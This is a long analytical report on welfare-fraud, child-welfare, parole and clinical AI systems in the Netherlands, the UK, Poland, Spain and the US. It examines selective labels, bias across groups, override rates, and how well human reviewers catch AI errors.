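An agency learns whether a claim is correct only if it investigates. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. Let $X$ stand for a claim's features, let $Y=1$ if the claim is wrong, and let $S=1$ if the agency investigates it. The agency wants to know $P(Y=1\mid X)$, the chance that a claim with those features is wrong. From its files, it can estimate only $P(Y=1\mid X,\,S=1)$, the same chance among claims it investigated. The two probabilities match if the agency chose at random among claims with the same features. They can differ widely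 if officials acted on tips or hunches that the data do not record.

In a hypothetical city with Rotterdam's rates, 21% of 10,000 claims are wrong. The city's model flags 1,000 claims, which are wrong 1.5 times as often as the average. It therefore catches 315 wrong claims and misses 1,785.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong claims | 315 | 1,785 | 2,100 |
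| Share wrong | 31.5% | 19.8% | 21% |

If the city investigates only flagged claims, it sees only the first column. It knows that its hit rate is 31.5%, but not whether that is better than random selection, and it never sees the 1,785 wrong claims that the model missed. If it also investigates 500 claims drawn at random from all 10,000, it should find about 105 wrong ones, or 21%, give or take four percentage points. The city can then estimate that the model's hit rate is about 1.5 times that of random selection and that the model misses about 85% of wrong claims.

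The same gap in the data can make officials' suspicions look confirmed. Suppose the city's claimants belong to two groups of 5,000, and 21% of claims are wrong in both. Officials distrust the first group, so they investigate 800 of its members and 200 of the second. They find 168 wrong claims in the first group and 42 in the second. If the city then treats every uninvestigated claim as correct, the first group appears to have four times the error rate. Investigators who follow a model trained on those records will return to the first group, and their findings will become the next year's labels.

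Rotterdam avoided the crudest version of this mistake by training its model only on people it had investigated, but the results could still be distorted. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of women being investigated mostly because of tips and men mostly through neighbourhood sweeps. If tips are right more often than sweeps, the model will associate being a woman with breaking the rules, even if women and men break them equally often.

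On the evidence so far, Rotterdam's fraud-risk model is a "broad only" case of misalignment. The model did what its training rewarded, but the past investigations it learned from were a poor stand-in for the rule-breaking the city wanted to find. Rotterdam's random investigations could have exposed the problem, but the city mixed their results in with the rest of the training data.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

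Amsterdam knew about these risks and tried to avoid them. Its Smart Check model screened new welfare applications and picked out those worth investigating. The city wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, outperform caseworkers, and let it investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a higher share of those it investigated. The model used only 15 features, none of which stated gender or ethnic background, and its design let people see how each feature affected the score. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied at once.

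The label was again a weak point. Smart Check learned from past investigations to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas the existing process flagged about 7% of recipients.

Before using the model live, the city tested it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In the test, people without Dutch nationality fared worse on some measures of fairness and better on another.

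| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern because investigators judged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating. The table implies rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. When rates differ like this, narrowing the gap between groups on one measure tends to widen it on another. Investigators' suspicions may have contributed to the difference, in which case part of the trade-off comes from how they labeled applicants.

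Amsterdam chose to equalize the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It reweighted past cases in the training data, for instance giving more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Applicants with a non-Western nationality had been almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. After the reweighting, this gap nearly vanished, but the gap for full-time parents grew.

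These results encouraged the city. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the next phase, believed they had vindicated the approach, according to a story published by the Pulitzer Center. The City of Amsterdam promised in the national algorithm register to decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

From June to August 2023 the model screened all incoming applications, and this time its flags led to real investigations. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The city investigated more applications than under the old process, but the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. In late November it announced that it would shelve the model.

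Part of the drop in performance has a simple explanation. Let $p$ be the share of applications that deserve investigation, $s$ the share of those that the model flags, and $f$ the share of all other applications that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical model flags 60% of the applications that deserve investigation ($s=0.6$) and 25% of those that don't ($f=0.25$). If half of all applications deserve investigation, as in Amsterdam's training data, 71% of the model's flags are correct. If only a fifth do, 38% of its flags are correct, even though the model distinguishes between applications equally well. Amsterdam flagged every application that scored above 0.56, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that this threshold was too low for the real population. A higher threshold would have led to fewer needless investigations.

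The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, because a lower share of problem cases would not by itself turn a disadvantage for one group into a disadvantage for another. Chance may have played a part, since three months of applications is a small sample to divide by nationality and gender. The city also could not compare the model with caseworkers screening similar applications at the same time, because the model had replaced the old process entirely.

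Smart Check is still the best documented of these systems. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from releasing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. But the arrangement let outsiders examine errors by group, which they had been unable to do in Rotterdam.

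### The DWP's housing-benefit model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores every recipient of housing benefit for the risk that the award is wrong, as Counsel's *Good decision making* explains. A high score can therefore reflect an honest mistake as well as fraud. The model did well in a pilot, but two-thirds of the claims it flagged over three years of use turned out to be legitimate, according to the press reports collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 738*. More than 200,000 people were investigated needlessly, which implies that the department flagged about 300,000 claims in all.

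The two-thirds figure covers only the claims that the model flagged, and most of the claims it did not flag may also have been correct. A hit rate of one in three would be excellent if only one claim in 20 were wrong, but no better than choosing claims at random if one in three were. Judging the model therefore requires a random sample of housing-benefit claims from the same years. The burden on claimants does not depend on that comparison. The department had approved the system on the basis of a pilot, and its reviewers then had to clear two people for each one whose claim was wrong. The public learned of the shortfall in June 2024, after three years of results.

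Pilots and forecasts can mislead even when staff carry out the reviews. The DWP also runs Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check claims that may be incorrect for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department expected 24% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 to be wrong, but 20% were, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*. The reviews still saved more than planned over three years.

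### The DWP's model for Universal Credit advances

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to cover bills before their first payment. When applications moved online, fraudsters took advantage, and auditors counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months. The DWP responded with several controls, including a model, in use since 2021–22, that scores each request before payment. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the model was trained on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's entry in a public register of algorithms, lists the outcomes of past advances as the model's target. Earlier decisions about whom to suspect may therefore have shaped the labels, as they did in Rotterdam.

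The department partly addresses the selective-labels problem by sending staff a random selection of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed with high-risk ones. Staff are not told which is which or that a model was involved. This can reveal fraud that the model missed and makes it harder for staff to defer to the score. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July, finds that requests flagged by the model were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the random sample.

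That figure needs some care. The department describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the ratio could not exceed 2. With fraud rates of $h$ among high-risk requests and $l$ among low-risk ones, the sample's average would be $(h+l)/2$, and

$$\frac{h}{(h+l)/2}=\frac{2h}{h+l}\le 2.$$

The department must therefore have drawn the same fraction of each group or adjusted the results afterwards. Even then, the ratio of 2.9 does not show how often the model is right. It would fit a model that is right 3% of the time when chance would give 1%, or one that is right 58% of the time when chance would give 20%. The department also counts a referral as correct whenever an official refuses the advance, so it is measuring the model against the judgement of its own staff.

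The assessment also compares groups. In the table below, a value of 1 would mean no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
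| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55–65 is the clearest sign of a fault. The model picked them out nearly three times as often as it did people aged 35–44, and those selections were correct much less often. (People over 66 were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.) The department acknowledges that for older groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

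The nationality result can be read in two ways. Staff refused flagged requests from non-UK and UK nationals about equally often, so a flag meant much the same for both groups. But the same figures imply that a non-UK national was at least 2.27 times as likely as a UK national to have a request flagged and then approved. Amsterdam chose a corresponding measure, and a ratio of about 1.3 between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants was part of why the city reworked its model before using it on anyone.

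Age was the only legally protected characteristic the DWP could test. Too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions for the assessment to cover sex or ethnicity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had also found disparities related to disability and marital status. That analysis became public only after a freedom-of-information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity.

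### The departments' defence

The DWP relies heavily on the fact that a person makes every decision. This safeguard does help people who request advances. When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was only one day, although a median does not show how long the slowest cases took. But human review does not prevent people from being wrongly selected for investigation. People wrongly flagged for housing-benefit checks were investigated before anyone cleared them, and Rotterdam's recipients could face a home visit. How often officials simply accept a model's output is a separate question, which the research on child welfare and benefits offices addresses more directly.

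The department also points to the scale of fraud, which is a serious argument. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives an estimate of £6.8 billion lost to benefit fraud in 2025–26. The department derives such estimates from statistical samples of claims, so they do not depend on what a fraud model flagged. However, the advances model addresses a much smaller problem. The DWP put fraud and error on advances at between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, against £20–85 million in 2021–22. The two ranges overlap, so they do not show how far fraud fell. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of the department's evidence to parliament, notes that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure advances fraud more precisely.

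The model also did not account for most of any fall in losses. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that it directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool. Targeted Case Reviews saved an estimated £581 million over a similar period. The model may deter some fraud that these figures do not count, but the billions lost across the whole benefits system do not measure its effect.

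A third defence is that publishing details would help fraudsters. The DWP gave this reason for withholding 17 fields of its register entry. Secrecy makes sense for the features that raise a score, since an organized gang could adapt its applications to avoid them. But the department also withheld how many requests the model flags and how complete its training data were, and it is harder to see how a fraudster would profit from knowing either. Without the number of flags, outsiders cannot calculate how many legitimate claimants the model affected. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* adds that the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

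Confidential review by an outside body is one way around the problem, but it has limits. The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by the advances model. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA closed the case in August after the department showed it classified information and assured it that nationality was not a risk factor. That assurance does not rule out a disparity. Smart Check had no ethnic or gender inputs either, and other features can act as proxies. The DWP's own figures showed that the advances model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Amsterdam's method, in which the agency runs outsiders' tests and publishes the totals, would keep the model's inputs confidential while letting others check the result.

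The DWP promised to retrain the advances model, and all the disparities above predate that change. In July 2026 it sent parliament's Public Accounts Committee a new assessment of the model's effectiveness, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

Figures remain difficult to get on request. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the requested figures. The wording may be accurate, because the advances model refers requests to staff who decide on payment, but the reply omits the system the question most obviously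 applied to.

The department is extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff still making all decisions. A wrong selection would affect people who already depend on the benefit. If the department keeps reviewing some claims chosen at random and some chosen by the present method, it can tell whether the model improves on either.

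## How far officials follow AI in child welfare and benefits offices

Human review, the safeguard that the DWP cites for its models, protects people only if the reviewer notices and corrects the AI's mistakes. Health services also rely on it when doctors sign AI-drafted notes or review refusals of treatment. Few agencies can tell how often reviewers catch mistakes, but a software fault in Pennsylvania and an experiment in California made it possible to measure this.

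### A natural experiment in Allegheny County

Staff on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses one model to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home and another to predict whether someone will report concerns about the child again. It converts the predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

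After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly feeding zeros into the tool, including for families' past contact with child welfare. This made some of the displayed scores wrong, although most were close to correct. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that the tool should have displayed and compared both sets with what staff did. An experiment that deliberately showed screeners wrong scores about real children would have been unethical. The analysis covered 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required staff to investigate.

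Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but among reports whose correctly calculated score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff mostly did not follow scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, against about 30% of the rest. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations suggest staff had good reason to act. In the 11–15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others.

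Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the top range, they were about as likely to investigate a family with an inflated score as one with a correct score. The 57% probably overstates the tool's influence. Most errors were small, so many of the mislabelled families would have scored just below the threshold, and staff might have investigated them anyway.

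Following a correct score can also lead to a wrong decision, because the score covers only some of what screeners have to consider, such as what the caller said and whether someone has recently investigated the family. Some recalculated inputs also differed from the originals because the records had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator. If investigations prompted such updates, recalculated scores would tend to be higher for families that staff had chosen to investigate, which would make staff look better at spotting errors than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores less than the false zeros did.

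The researchers could not test why staff caught so many errors, but they suggest two conditions helped. Staff could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The fault was an ordinary software bug, so the case is evidence about overreliance rather than misalignment.

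### The trial of chatbot help for food-assistance caseworkers

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's accuracy affects people who answer questions about SNAP's rules. The 125 participants worked for Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits, not for the government. The officials who decide claims have more training in the rules.

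Each participant answered 45 multiple-choice questions based on errors that auditors often find in SNAP cases. Two experts had confirmed the correct answer to each question. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot suggestion with each one. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance with a large language model, so they could control how many were wrong, from none to 21. This gave ten accuracy levels from 53% to 100%.

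The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers with a chatbot did better at every level of chatbot accuracy, scoring 57% with the least accurate chatbots (53–73% accurate), 73% with the middle range (80–93%) and 76% with the most accurate (96–100%). These averages don't show how much harm individual wrong suggestions did. The table below covers the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion. The last column is calculated from the other three.

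| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

To get the break-even figure, let $n$, $c$ and $w$ be the shares of caseworkers who answer correctly with no suggestion, a correct one and a wrong one. If the chatbot is right a share $a$ of the time, its users answer correctly $ac+(1-a)w$ of the time. That is better than working alone only if

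$$a>\frac{n-w}{c-w}.$$

Even a poor chatbot helps caseworkers on hard questions, because they answer few of those correctly on their own. On easy questions, a chatbot has to be right about four times in five to avoid lowering caseworkers' accuracy, though this figure is rough because it rests on only four questions. The calculation assumes that people follow good and bad chatbots equally readily, as they did in this trial. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

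A real chatbot built by Nava, a company that develops technology for public services, inspired the trial. Nava's chatbot answered 85% of the study's questions correctly in multiple-choice form and 76% when they were open-ended, which is closer to real use. If it were no more accurate than that on easy questions, it would add little to what caseworkers already knew, or even make their answers less accurate.

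Gosciak and colleagues think the larger problem is that caseworkers don't use good advice. As the chatbot's accuracy rose above about 80%, the caseworkers' scores fell further behind the chatbot's. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

Both problems might be smaller in a real office. The researchers asked caseworkers in the study not to look anything up, and the suggestions did not include the policy citations that Nava's chatbot provides. On the other hand, 37% of participants failed an attention check, and real caseworkers can be distracted too. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot in which 61 caseworkers had access to the real chatbot. About 65% of them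 used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly 560 in all, and use declined over time. An override rate would not reflect this kind of underreliance, because caseworkers who stop opening the chatbot have no suggestions to override.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

Most agencies have no experiment or software fault to learn from, and the easiest figure for them to produce is the override rate. Poland's was very low. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used a 24-item questionnaire and a secret scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% were placed in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III could not join the regular employment programmes.

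Officials could change a profile, but they accepted the automatic result in 99.4% of cases, according to a 2015 report cited by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues in *Time to Question if We Should*. A later study put the override rate at under 4%. Delobelle and colleagues add that counsellors accepted even profiles they knew were wrong. The software recorded each override and required a reason for it, but accepting a profile required no explanation.

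Officials disagreed with the algorithm more often than the logs showed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that officials were critical of the algorithm and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. An official who expected the wrong profile could choose questionnaire answers that would produce a different one, and the log would record this as agreement with the computer.

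Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. It scores each prisoner on 43 risk factors, and its conclusions go into the report a judge receives when a prisoner applies for parole (Euronews, 2024). Staff can disagree with the tool, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluations seem to match it in the "great majority" of cases. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, concludes that staff mostly appear to accept the tool's results by default.

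Another explanation for the agreement is that the tool and the staff are usually right about the same prisoners. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If he is right, more overrides could keep more prisoners inside who could safely have been released.

Outcomes are only partial evidence of whether risk ratings were accurate. The Eticas Foundation cites a study of 410 prisoners given temporary release in 2010, in which 42.7% of those rated at medium or high risk of violent offending did not reoffend. This is not an error rate, because a high risk of offending is not a certainty. The selective-labels problem also applies, since nobody knows what prisoners refused release would have done.

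### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and officials override three. They may have caught three errors or rejected three correct recommendations. The table assumes that each case has only two possible decisions.

| | Officials catch three errors | Officials catch no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
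| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 of 90 | 3 of 90 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong final decisions | 7 | 13 |

In the second office, human review has made the results worse than full automation would have, yet both offices report the same override rate. Telling them apart requires two rates, each conditional on whether the AI was right:

$$\text{overreliance}=\frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}}$$

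$$\text{underreliance}=\frac{\text{correct recommendations rejected}}{\text{all correct recommendations}}$$

Overreliance is 70% in the first office and 100% in the second. Underreliance is zero in the first and 3.3% in the second. If $e$ is the AI's error rate, $O$ is overreliance and $U$ is underreliance, the override rate $R$ is

$$R=e(1-O)+(1-e)U.$$

Many combinations of $O$ and $U$ can therefore produce the same override rate. But if the error rate $e$ is known, the override rate $R$ sets a minimum for $O$. Officials cannot catch more errors than they override, so $O$ must be at least $1-R/e$. If one in ten Polish profiles had been wrong, an override rate of 0.6% would mean that officials openly corrected at most 6% of the errors.

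Nobody can calculate the real error rate of Poland's system for profiling unemployed people. The law required help to suit each person's needs, but the labour ministry tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two, without analysing what they needed or estimating their chances of finding work. Officials therefore had no correct answer to check the computer's result against. On the evidence available, this is "broad only" misalignment.

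The questions in the SNAP trial had correct answers, so any caseworker who answered wrongly after seeing a correct suggestion had failed to follow it. This underreliance was 27% across the 35 questions and 32% on the hard ones. After a wrong suggestion, 81% of answers were wrong, but that figure could overstate overreliance because some caseworkers may have picked a different wrong option from the chatbot's.

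The overreliance formula also counts errors that the official had no realistic chance of spotting. To separate these out, an agency has to know what its staff would have decided alone. The trial's control group got 38% of the 35 questions right, and wrong suggestions cut this to 19%. Wrong suggestions therefore eliminated about half of the correct answers that caseworkers would otherwise have given, which is a better measure of the harm than the 81%.

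An agency that wanted to calculate these rates would need the following fields in its log.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Case number, time and system version | Links the recommendation to the decision and to later outcomes |
| Inputs as the system received them, with any edits by staff | Exposes faults like Allegheny's and workarounds like Poland's |
| Output exactly as displayed | Shows what the official was responding to, which may differ from what the system should have produced |
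| The official's own judgement before seeing the output, at least for a sample | Shows which errors they could have corrected |
| Final decision, with reasons whether or not it follows the AI | Identifies overrides without making agreement the easier choice |
| Correct answer, who established it and how the case was chosen for checking | Separates good overrides from bad ones |

Agencies rarely record whether the AI's recommendation was correct, because someone has to investigate the case again, preferably without seeing the AI's output or the first official's decision. Auditing a random sample of cases makes this affordable, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, an audit of 500 cases will include only about 50 wrong ones. An overreliance rate of 70% measured on those 50 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

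### The disagreement over human review

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the Allegheny results show the risks of full automation. If the county had acted on scores alone, the false zeros would have determined which families it investigated. Staff prevented much of that, even though overriding a mandatory label required a supervisor's approval.

*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of Spanish risk tools including RisCanvi, argues by contrast that the human oversight required by the European Union's AI Act is ineffective in practice, because the efficiency of algorithms weakens officials' ability to decide for themselves. It calls for a "reserve of humanity" to restore deliberation to public decisions. Poland's 99.4% acceptance rate supports this pessimism about oversight, as does the finding that caseworkers abandoned correct answers to easy questions when a chatbot contradicted them.

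Much of this evidence is compatible, because the reviewers worked under different conditions. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the original records, so they could notice that a score looked wrong. The caseworkers in the SNAP trial had only their memory of the rules. Better access to sources might help those caseworkers, but it would have done less for the Polish counsellors who already knew that a profile was wrong and needed to be able to correct it without inviting scrutiny. All three arrangements would satisfy a law that only requires a human to make the final decision.

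Giving officials more freedom to override AI recommendations also carries risks. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode a tool's low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This widened the racial gap in detention after the courts adopted the tool. An agency therefore needs to check both its overrides and the AI's recommendations for errors and bias.

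Explaining the AI's recommendations, a popular remedy, may not be enough. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with help from models that were right 76% and 62% of the time, respectively. Some participants also saw a language model's analysis of how each fact about the person might have led to the recommendation, but this did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers had asked the language model to justify whatever the AI recommended, so it produced plausible arguments for wrong answers too. In a second experiment, an algorithm chose which pieces of analysis to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted to them. This reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate, but nobody has yet shown that it would work for officials handling real cases under time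 pressure.

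## Chatbots at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

To tell whether people rely on AI too much or too little, we need a record of what the AI produced and whether it was right. Two health-care providers that deployed similar language models differed sharply in the records they kept. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest health system, gave its staff two general-purpose chatbots and kept almost no evidence of how they affected patients' care. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, logged every alert from its AI assistant, including alerts it hid from half of its clinicians so that it could compare the two groups. Penda is private, so this was not a government deployment, but a public health service could collect the same evidence.

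### What VA staff use the chatbots for

VA allows staff to enter patient information into Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and VA GPT, a chatbot the department built. A clinician pastes in material such as a visit transcript and adds a prompt, and the chatbot returns a draft that the clinician can copy into the patient's record. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published in June 2026, found that VA had no way to measure how much staff used the chatbots for clinical work.

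The inspectors instead looked at an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. Staff had uploaded 135 prompts, of which the inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care and six for other purposes. The sample shows what kinds of clinical work staff do with the chatbots, but not how often, because colleagues may have used a shared prompt thousands of times or never.

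The number of users is also unknown. VA's two online discussion sites about AI had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that some outlets reported more than 15,000 staff using the chatbots, apparently by adding these two figures. But the same person could be active on both sites, and people can discuss a chatbot without using it in patient care.

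### Why VA did not class the chatbots as high-impact

A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes uses with a significant effect on health. VA put Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to visits and drafts notes, in this category, so VA had to test the scribe before deployment, assess its impact, monitor its performance, train its users and provide human oversight. VA did not put the chatbots in the category, although most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe.

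VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines, and that users were responsible for what they did with them. The inspectors called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chatbot writes new text. A clinician can therefore check a search result by looking at who wrote the page, but has to compare a drafted note with what happened during the visit.

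The high-impact category applies to uses of AI, so the same chatbot can be low-impact when staff use it to draft an email and high-impact when they use it to draft a diagnosis. This weakens a better defence, that the chatbots are office tools that some staff happen to use for clinical work. One leader told the inspectors that neither was built for clinical purposes. VA's public inventory of AI uses had a label for uses that an agency had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA applied this label to none of its 367 entries.

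The leaders also explained that they had put quick access to the chatbots ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the policy was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The White House memorandum partly supported this approach. It directed agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation, but it also required precautions in proportion to the risk.

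Delaying the chatbots would have lost staff time. VA (2025), the department's AI strategy, estimates that VA GPT saves each user about ten hours a month at a cost of $1.25. Even half that would be a lot of time for an overstretched health service. But if VA could estimate the hours saved, it could also have checked a sample of the drafts for errors. After the inspector general issued a preliminary warning in January 2026, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions. VA had no data on how often staff caught the chatbots' mistakes.

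### How often AI-drafted notes are wrong

The inspectors had no VA data, so they cited a published study of AI-drafted clinical notes. It found that 1.5% of the content was hallucinated, or made up, and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. Multiplying these figures gives rates of about 0.7% for major hallucinations and 0.6% for major omissions.

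These rates sound low, but a note contains many sentences. If each sentence has a 0.66% chance of containing a major hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a 25-sentence note contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0066)^{25}\approx 15\%.$$

In practice errors probably cluster in difficult visits, which would make the share of affected notes smaller.

The study may also be a poor guide to VA's chatbots. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on AI summaries of medical text, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, so the inspectors' figure is at the bottom of that range. Prompt wording can greatly affect the number of errors, and VA did not evaluate the prompts its staff wrote or shared. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for their review. They used standardized prompts that colleagues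 had evaluated, then checked the output against the originals.

### Why the absence of reports is not evidence of safety

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which the department shares with the military's Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

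A report would mention AI only after a chain of events. A draft has to contribute to an error or near miss, someone has to notice and report it, and that person has to know that a chatbot was involved and write it down. If $n$ is the number of AI-drafted notes, $h$ the share that contribute to a mishap, $r$ the share of mishaps that staff report, and $a$ the share of those reports that mention AI, the expected number of mentions is

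$$M=n\,h\,r\,a.$$

If staff drafted 100,000 notes with AI in a year and one in 100 contributed to a mishap, there would be 1,000 mishaps. If staff reported one mishap in ten and one in 100 of those reports mentioned the chatbot, there would be only one mention of AI on average, and a 37% chance of none. These numbers are invented, but VA did not know the real value of any of the four factors.

The last factor was probably very small. The reporting system had no category for AI, and the AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that staff might file an incident under its outcome without identifying the chatbot's role. In a health system with 215 high-impact uses of AI, some reports should mention AI in passing even if it never caused harm, so finding no mention at all is suspicious. The most likely explanation is that people filling in the form did not think to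 record it.

### Tagging AI-written records

VA also could not go back and look for AI errors, because nothing in a patient's record showed whether AI had drafted it. If the department learned that a popular shared prompt tended to drop drug allergies from summaries, it would have no way to find and warn the affected patients. It could not compare error rates in notes written with and without a chatbot either.

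A tag reading only "AI-assisted" would let VA count AI-drafted notes and audit a random sample of them. To trace an error to its cause, VA would also need the tool's version, the prompt and the chatbot's original draft. Without that draft, an investigator can't tell whether the AI invented a symptom or the clinician added it while editing.

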